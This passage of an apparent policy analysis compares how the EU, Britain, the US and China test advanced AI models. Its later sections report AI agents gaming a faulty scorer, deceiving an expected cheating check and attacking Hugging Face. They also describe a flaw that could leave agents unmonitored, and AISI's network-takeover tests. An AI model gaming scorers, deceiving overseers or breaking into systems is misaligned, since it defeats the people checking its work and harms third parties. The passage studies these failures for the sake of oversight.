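If a developer would earn an extra €60 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and faces a fine of up to €600 million, the Commission needs a better than 10% chance of catching it to deter the early release. That chance must be higher if the fine is likely to be below the maximum. The developer could also lose the European market. Regnier reminded developers of that risk in September, when he said it was "high time" for them to get their advanced models under control, according to Cornelißen.

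The value of $p$ varies widely between breaches. When a developer refuses access or ignores a letter, the Commission always knows, so $p$ is close to 1 and a small legal team can make the threat effective. A company that submits a report based on weak tests is much less likely to be caught. The report looks complete, and the Commission will find the weakness only if somebody competent questions the method or repeats the test, so $p$ depends directly on staff. The threat also does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe sees no reason to worry.

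So the threat of a fine can get a regulator through the door, but it cannot do the testing once the regulator is inside.

The Commission's record with online platforms gives this argument some support. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. These duties took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but according to an article in Lawfare, platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission investigating. The article does not measure that change. The DSA team also had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law.

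Enforcing the DSA has also given the Commission practice in demanding technical access. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system, which chooses the posts that users see, and for access to some of its commercial APIs. Such APIs return existing posts and accounts, which investigators can count and compare. A model instead generates its output in response to a prompt, and the result depends on how good the prompt is. So a team that knows how to investigate a platform would still have to learn elicitation, or how to prompt a model to show what it can do, before it could trust a low score on a dangerous ability.

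Hiring experts case by case solves the staffing problem better, as NASA's help in the Toyota inquiry showed, provided the regulator knows enough to direct them. But NASA's engineers spent four months on the code, and AI companies can replace a leading model in about that time. The Office would therefore do best to keep a few evaluators under contract with their tests already written, so that it can start testing when a case opens without first calling for applications.

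The remaining option is to make developers produce the evidence. Medicines regulation works roughly this way, since the company pays for the trials and the regulator reviews the data. This requires little of the AI Office, which can send the same questions to every developer, and the people who know the model best do the work. According to tportal, Delescluse has said the Commission has ways to make companies use state-of-the-art evaluation methods.

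The regulator then depends on the developer's tests to understand the model. A developer could report that no prompt brought out dangerous knowledge, as in the unlearning experiment, and leave out that fine-tuning restores it. Every answer would be truthful, but the Commission would wrongly believe the knowledge was gone. Someone at the Office would have to know enough to ask for the fine-tuning result, and ideally would check it.

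The Office would need to check only some of a developer's tests. Suppose it repeats one in ten, chosen at random after the report arrives. If three of the tests are misleading, it has about a 27% chance of picking at least one of them ($1-0.9^3$), and the developer cannot know in advance which ones are safe to neglect. By the inequality above, even that chance could deter deliberate cheating if the fine is large. Random checks will do less about tests that the developer never thought to run, and they work only if the people repeating a test are good enough to notice what is wrong with it.

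The claim that a right without staff offers limited oversight is therefore mostly correct. With about 37 people and some contractors, the Office can still make developers answer, punish a refusal, and probably examine one or two models closely. It is unlikely to keep up with every important release from every leading company, and developers can work this out.

A unit that can examine only a few models must also decide which risks to leave unexamined. After the Hugging Face attack, hacking and loss of control are the obvious priorities, and they suit the staff's background in cybersecurity. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in Dagens PS against spending all the Commission's resources on those two risks and basing supervision on headlines. Other systemic risks, such as large-scale manipulation, may never produce an incident as visible as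 a break-in, so a small office that waits for incidents could go years without testing for them.

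## Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more people who can test a model than the EU's AI Office does, but unlike the Office, it has no general legal right to demand access to one. It relies on agreements with developers, as does its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 several members of Congress proposed making access compulsory, but they disagreed about who should get it.

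### AISI's staff, money and access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It cannot fine a developer or delay a release. AISI reports that it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to policy, operations and strategy teams. The technical staff alone are nearly three times as many people as the EU's whole unit A3. AISI also pays better than most of the civil service.

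Some of AISI's technical staff research how to make models safer, or how society can cope with their misuse, instead of testing models. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing, but it shares the machines with other researchers, so this isn't comparable to a budget of its own.

Its senior staff know the companies well. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ. People with this background know what tools and model versions a developer is likely to have and can ask for them by name, but they may find it harder to be tough on former colleagues.

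DSIT (2026) reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. AISI began this work in 2023, so it has tested about one model a month on average.

The agreements give AISI access to models before their release and, AISI says, privileged access to how companies develop them. Sometimes AISI gets a version that customers never see. The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in September 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's model before its release, with the company's cyber filters switched off. This let AISI measure what the model itself would do, not just what the filters let through.

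### The Mythos tests

The AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show what a capable public tester can do with early access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first round, from April 2026.

AISI began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

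Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it try ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) per attempt.

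Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even so, the result says a good deal about risk, because an attacker who fails can try again. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

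$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83.$$

This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. Nobody could notice them in AISI's simulation, because the network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that are common in real companies. The model was also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

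The result could also understate the model's ability. Mythos Preview was still improving with larger budgets at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems. A reader who saw only the score might have taken it as reassurance about power stations.

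After these tests AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this checkpoint took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

The improvement is probably real, because the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The rise from three successes to six could by itself be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change an assessment as much as a new release can. A regulator that tested only the first version would still have believed that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

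The tests also went out of date quickly. AISI uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to track how long a task a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take a human eight hours or more, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Once a model solves every task, the test cannot measure how much better it is than the previous model. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences.

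None of this required access to the model's internals. AISI needed the model before release, permission to use it for hacking, a large number of tokens, and staff who could build a realistic network and work out why the model had got stuck. A legal right of access would secure the first three but not the staff.

### What the developer still decides

A developer that gives access by agreement also decides how much to give. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Among outside evaluators generally, they found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

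A week is enough to run existing tests. If the model fails in a surprising way, evaluators have little time to find out why, as AISI did with Cooling Tower, or to design a new test around the failure. Evaluators who run out of time are also more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, so results from short tests tend to understate what a model can do.

The developer also controls how deep the access goes, including whether evaluators get a version without refusals, whether the filters are removed, and whether evaluators can fine-tune the model. Some of these choices reveal information the developer would rather keep secret, and they take staff time because engineers have to set up and monitor the access. Once a newer model replaces the one tested, the developer can switch the old one off, and then nobody outside can repeat the tests. Charnock and colleagues argue for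 continued access to old versions for this reason. Continued access would also make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

An institute that needs access to the developer's next model has a reason to soften a damaging public report on the current one, even if the developer never asks it to. AISI's report on Mythos Preview was blunt, but it described a powerful model, which does a developer less harm than a report that its safeguards don't work. Outsiders cannot tell how often an institute has held something back.

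A developer can refuse access, or offer it to one government and not another. Anthropic did the latter in spring 2026, when AISI had access to Mythos and the European Commission did not. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was then limiting the model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. Restricting such a model to a small group is a sensible precaution, but under a voluntary system the company decides which governments are included.

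### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. In November 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026).

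In February 2025 the institute also authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf, using criteria the two would develop together. Developers could have their models tested and choose whether to share the results with the government. Because they could withhold bad ones, the results the government saw would tend to look better than the full set. Scale AI is an awkward choice of tester because its main business is supplying training data for AI.

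CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could publish the results without worrying about losing access to the next model, so the American government is in some ways freer to examine Chinese models than American ones.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent, and cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. A June 2026 draft bill, which Congress has not passed, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

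One advantage the government has over any private tester is its classified knowledge about weapons, which helps it judge whether a model's answer is really dangerous. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that using this knowledge in model tests requires security clearances and arrangements for sharing data between agencies, which do not yet exist in usable form.

### What the 2026 proposals would compel

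President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept testing voluntary. It told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The same week, OpenAI went further and proposed a legal requirement for CAISI to evaluate leading models before release. Under its plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan observes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of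 a model that failed.

The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to give access, but mostly to private firms. The largest developers, those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. They would have to give the assessor timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems", and anything else reasonably necessary for the work.

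"Systems" presumably includes the models. But the bill defines "model weight" elsewhere and doesn't use the term in this clause, so a developer could argue that an assessor is entitled only to use the model, not to inspect its weights. The assessor must at least record in its report any material limit on its access.

The assessor's job is to judge whether the developer manages catastrophic risks adequately. This might involve extensive testing or mostly reading documents, depending on the methods the department accepts when it grants the licence. The government could read the full report and its supporting material, and could order an extra assessment, for instance to check a finding or follow up a serious incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no right for the government to test a model itself.

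The bill is stronger than the EU's law in two respects. It covers models that a developer uses only internally, whereas the Commission probably cannot demand access to a model before it goes on the market. It also treats each day of a violation as a separate offence, punishable by up to $1 million. A developer that refused access for a year would therefore risk about $365 million, which is less than the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion but grows for as long as the refusal lasts.

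The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Without testers of its own, the department would rely on evidence from the private assessors, who must report such a risk within 72 hours, and from developers' incident reports.

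The bill grew out of a June draft that gave CAISI a larger role. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would have established CAISI in law. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would also have certified the private assessors, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft included a voluntary federal testing programme. The July bill never mentions CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* complains that the bill gives the work to a new under secretary who would have no dedicated funding or hiring powers, and 180 days to write most of the rules.

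The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a model before release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release, and would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

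This kind of deadline protects developers from an agency that never finishes, but it also means that some reviews may go unfinished when the agency is busy. Suppose the agency can complete three reviews in 30 days and five developers submit models at once. It can finish the last two within the extension only if hardly anyone submits another model in the second month. Developers choose their own release dates, so one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model when the agency was busiest. Without the deadline, though, two developers would have to wait for reasons unrelated to their models.

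| Proposal | Who gets access | Is access compulsory? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Government agencies | No | No |
| OpenAI's plan, June | CAISI | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Yes | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act, November | NSA | Yes | Generally, unless the review is late |

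Stronger proposals have followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Under each, a new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up an evaluation regime for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Trahan published an outline of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but the text of the bill had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, has also released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*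 (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in both parties, but predicts that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Whether testing institutes should have legal powers

One argument for making tests compulsory is that voluntary testing works least well on the models that most need it. A developer that agrees to a test gains benefits such as free expertise and a better reputation, but risks an embarrassing result, so a developer that expects its model to do badly has the most reason to refuse. The leading American companies have all signed agreements, which suggests that this has not yet been a serious problem. But signing doesn't commit a company to much if it can still decide how much time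 the testers get.

A legal right would also make the tester more independent, because the developer would have to hand over its next model even if AISI published a damaging result.

Developers might have their own reasons to prefer a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, American companies already face something like an approval process, though the June order rules out a compulsory one. A company that gives way to informal pressure gets no written reasons and no decision it can appeal, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would get a hearing and could then go to court.

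Defenders of agreements worry that engineers would be less candid with a regulator. A developer's engineers may tell a visiting researcher which safeguard they trust least, because she can help them fix it. If she worked for a body that could fine the company, its lawyers would want to approve every answer. A legal duty can also lead companies to give only what the law requires. AISI got the newer Mythos checkpoint without a law. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could have argued that such an update was too minor to count as a "substantial modification".

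This worry is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a legal power reduces companies' candour. The EU's experience after the summer's break-ins is ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily despite the prospect of compulsion, but the AI Office still needed more than they gave.

Agreements also let testers change their methods quickly. Khan notes that when an American agency revises a binding requirement, it has to publish the change, take comments and give reasons. This process protects the public from an agency that has grown too close to the companies, and it lets developers plan. But AISI's cyber tasks became too easy within months, and a test fixed by regulation might be obsolete before the agency finished replacing it. Congress could avoid most of this delay by making access compulsory and leaving the choice of tests to the evaluators, as the EU has done.

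A legal right of access can be combined with testing by agreement. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as access to the model before release, a version that does not refuse requests, and several weeks to test both, and leave deeper work to agreement. It could also separate the testers from the officials who impose fines, and limit what the testers may pass on to them. That limit would need an exception for urgent dangers, since no government could accept its own scientists keeping quiet about one. The exception would make engineers a little more guarded about their worst problems, which testers most want to hear about.

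A power to require tests might rarely be used, because a developer that knew the institute could require a test would have less to gain by refusing a voluntary one. But the threat would be credible only if the institute had the staff to carry out the test, and an American agency given AISI's task would first have to hire such staff.

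## China's compulsory tests before public release

In China, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must have it assessed and filed with the state. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed a national filing for 1,245 generative AI services, including 133 in September and October, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Britain's AISI has tested about one model a month, but the comparison is loose because the Chinese figures count services, not models, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains. Chinese companies can also do much of the testing themselves.

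### Which services must file

The basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so a company can keep a powerful model in-house without filing it.

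Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for an assessment before launch. The Library reads the final version as still requiring an application to the CAC, but in AGORA's translation the provider carries out the assessment, which fits better with the national standard described below. The final article doesn't say "before launch", but Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a legal guide from 2026, treats filing as a step to complete before a product goes online. The CAC can therefore learn of a new model before its release, whereas the EU's AI Office probably has no right to examine one until release day.

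A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers, needs a national filing, which it submits through the local CAC office. A company that only calls a filed model through an API registers its application with the local office, which is simpler. Local offices had registered 955 such applications by the end of October.

According to Mondaq, writing prompts or connecting a document library generally leaves a model's original filing valid, but substantial retraining may require a new one. No public rule defines how much fine-tuning counts as substantial retraining. This matters for safety because even brief fine-tuning can restore dangerous knowledge that had been removed from a model, as in the unlearning experiment.

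In February 2026 Beijing officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Some filings may take far longer. Apple completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, under a filing number containing the digits 20250616, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). Those digits may be the application date, 16 June 2025, in which case approval took almost 13 months.

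### The questions and the pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is not binding in itself, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services. It follows a technical document of February 2024, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, also meant for companies' self-assessments. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

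The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography, and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

A company prepares by writing three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month:

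- at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, to test whether the model's answers contain prohibited content;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health.

It also compiles at least 10,000 keywords, for screening text automatically, and updates them weekly.

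The assessor then draws questions at random from the banks. Suppose a model produces the results in the fourth column.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 clean answers | 930, pass |
| Content, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 clean answers | 915, pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals | 288, pass |
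| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refusals | 17, fail |

The model fails because it has to meet every pass mark and it refused two more harmless questions than allowed. The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics.

The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so the 90% mark applies to answers that the service has not yet filtered. This makes a 10% failure rate less surprising in a country with strict censorship. A company also needs filters and staff to monitor the service after launch.

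A company that tests itself can draw another sample if it doesn't like the first. Suppose its model wrongly refuses 30 of the 500 harmless questions, or 6%. A random draw of 300 contains 18 of those questions on average, but there is about a 17% chance that it contains 15 or fewer and the model passes. Over four separate draws, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-0.17)^4 \approx 0.53.$$

An official who wanted to prevent this could draw the questions herself, or bring questions that the company has never seen.

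### What officials check

The official texts describe the test in more detail than the role of officials. The Measures do not require the CAC to test a model itself, or specify how many questions its staff should ask. The national office completes the filings and publishes the list, while local offices handle applications and register products built on filed models. The standard is meant as a reference for regulators and outside testing bodies, so an official could repeat the company's test with the same samples and pass marks, but this does not show how often officials do so.

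According to a lawyer's article on Mondaq, a filing generally has to explain where the model came from, what data trained it, what the service can do and how the company controls its risks. The article also describes a local inspection of a company that had added an already filed model to its product and assumed it needed to do nothing more. Officials told the company to file or register. A legal guide is useful evidence of how companies get into trouble, but not of what questions officials put to a model.

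Article 19 of the Measures lets inspectors demand more than a model's outputs. A company must explain the sources and types of its training data, the rules its staff used to label that data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". The article does not mention source code or weights, but an inspector could argue that technical support includes a version of the model without refusal training, or computers on which to fine-tune it. Article 19 requires inspectors to protect trade secrets but, unlike the EU's rules, does not require them to give reasons or to match the access to a stated purpose.

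Reported inspections have mostly concerned paperwork and content. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models and checked how companies managed their training data, controlled content and labelled AI-generated material. The same review finds that local penalties that year mainly involved content and missing filings. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's CAC office summoned a company whose chatbot characters produced vulgar material.

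In April 2026 the CAC began another campaign and made unfiled services one of its first targets. By the end of the first phase, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products for violations of all kinds. This enforcement gives the filing duty some force. The authorities can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation, and they can block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

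### Why ordinary staff can run the system

China had 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and added almost 500 in the next ten months. At the September and October rate, about 130 filings would be in progress at any time if each took two months, as in Beijing. Beijing had about 30% of the national total in January, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), so its office would be handling about 40.

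That is manageable because the standard fixes the risks, sample sizes and pass marks in advance, so nobody has to design an experiment for each model. People must judge at least 1,600 answers, which would take 27 hours at a minute each. The standard also calls for them to check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, which would take another 67 hours at the same rate for a text model. If officials repeated all of this for each of the roughly 66 new filings a month, they would need about 39 people, which is close to the size of the EU's unit A3.

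The Chinese staff would also need different skills. Someone who knows the content rules can decide whether an answer insults a national hero or discriminates by region, usually from that answer alone. The regulator already supervises websites for such material. Judging whether a model could plan a cyberattack takes specialists and many attempts, as AISI's tests of Mythos showed.

Leaving the first round of testing to the company saves even more labour, but the company then writes the questions and so controls how hard the test is. The standard encourages it to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test again. If the same questions appear in the assessment, the model may score well only because it has learned them. Monthly updates help, provided the new questions aren't minor variations on the old ones.

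Companies mostly oversee updates to their own models. After an important update, the company is supposed to repeat its own safety assessment and keep the record. The CAC's notice lists only one service whose filed information changed in September and October. More than 1,200 services are on file, so many updates probably go ahead without a change to the filing.

### Dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour

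The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to build a weapon, break into a computer or escape human control. A question about explosives might fall under terrorism or other illegal content, but the test would measure whether the model gives a prohibited answer. A model that can explain how to make a weapon but reliably refuses to do so would pass. Because the prescribed tests consist of questions and answers, they also would not show what a model can do as an agent with tools and hours to work on a task.

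The pass marks are a poor fit for severe risks, even when the questions cover them, because they apply to each test as a whole and set no minimum for any single risk. For example, at least 50 of the 2,000 content questions and at least 20 of the 500 questions to refuse must concern promotion of terrorism. In banks of the minimum size, a random sample would include about 25 of these content questions and 12 of these questions to refuse. A model could fail all of them and still pass, since it may give 100 bad answers in the content test and miss 15 refusals. A political regulator may be able to tolerate a few bad answers that a filter will probably catch, but even one answer with instructions for a biological weapon may be too many.

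The standard's only provision on hidden behaviour is that companies should regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for instance by further training. But the assessor checks this by reading the company's plans and records, so a company with a weak detection method and good records would pass.

The checks on training data are unlikely to find a backdoor either. If 250 documents in a training set of ten million are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. Software is also required to check at least a tenth of the data, which would include about 25 of the poisoned documents. But the software looks for prohibited content, and a poisoned document can consist of harmless words.

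CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce even the standard's stricter requirements, given the competition between Chinese companies and how fast they release models. "Safety" also has a wider meaning in China than in Britain or the EU. In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of a draft companion standard on training data, safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A regulator elsewhere could adopt the random samples, the fixed pass marks and the penalty for refusing harmless questions without adopting China's list of risks.

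Some newer Chinese rules extend beyond prohibited content. The revised Cybersecurity Law, now in force, includes an article that calls for monitoring and assessing AI risks. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft rules on ethics reviews, under which outside experts would have to re-examine certain research projects after a first review. These included projects on highly autonomous decision-making systems, according to Mondaq. Ten departments issued the rules in spring 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree.

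An ethics review can start while a model is still in development, whereas the filing system does not require a review that early. But reviewers who read a project plan learn what its developers intend, and a model can gain dangerous abilities that no one intended.

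## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A regulator with too few testers could rely on specialists from outside government whom the AI companies let in. In November 2026 the European Commission's AI Office defined "embedded evaluation" as giving qualified, independent outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period so that they can assess systemic risks. Someone who tests a model through an interface learns how it answers, while an embedded evaluator can also learn how the company uses the model in its own work, what permissions its agents have, and whether anyone reviews the alarms.

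### Employee-like access

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the practice in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper from the research organisation GovAI. They argue that an evaluator should have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who try to make models act as their developers intend. Charnock also led the study that proposed the three access levels.

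The evaluator would cross-check evidence from the company's systems, staff and documents. Suppose a company claims in its safety report that a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions by its agents. She can try to get a harmful action past the monitor, ask the engineer who runs it which cases worry him, and read the log of past alarms to see how long people took to respond.

METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The evaluator found several new weaknesses, including a flaw in how the system labelled agents' activity that could have left some of it unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model would not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the monitoring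 system.

Working on site can also be safer for the developer than remote access, since the evaluator uses the company's computers and nobody has to send passwords over the internet. Attackers target evaluators too. According to METR's *Updates*, they stole one of METR's keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

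However, an evaluator on a company laptop can hardly keep her tests secret from the company. Some remote arrangements offer more secrecy. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described one in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A regulator might therefore want both embedded evaluators to examine the company's systems and secret tests to evaluate the model.

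Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover at least alignment and how the developer monitors and restricts its internal agents. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

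The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments in a public letter that sets minimum conditions for their credibility. Under these conditions, as reported in the white paper, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid payments that depend on the result and significant commercial ties to the developer.

The white paper compares a continuous team with the resident inspectors in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot slaughter animals for food without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors work for the government, which chooses them and can halt a plant's operations. An evaluator invited by an AI company may see just as much but has no recourse if the company ends the arrangement.

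### What the Hugging Face records revealed

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what an outsider can learn from a company's records. In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking tests on tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

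About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They were trying to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

An evaluator with access only to an interface would have had little chance of predicting this. She could ask a model whether it would break into another company's systems, and it might well refuse. The behaviour arose from many copies of several models working in parallel on faulty tasks, connected by a channel nobody had intended. To reproduce it, she would need to know how OpenAI ran its tests.

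The investigators also needed people to explain the records. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put a lot of work into deceiving it. The investigators came to understand that OpenAI had never built that check, but they could not have learned this from the agents' messages. They also mistook a recurring label for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

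OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators returned once to run more experiments and ask how OpenAI had assembled the data. They returned again because their draft had noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A regulator that made only one request for documents would have worked from the incomplete set.

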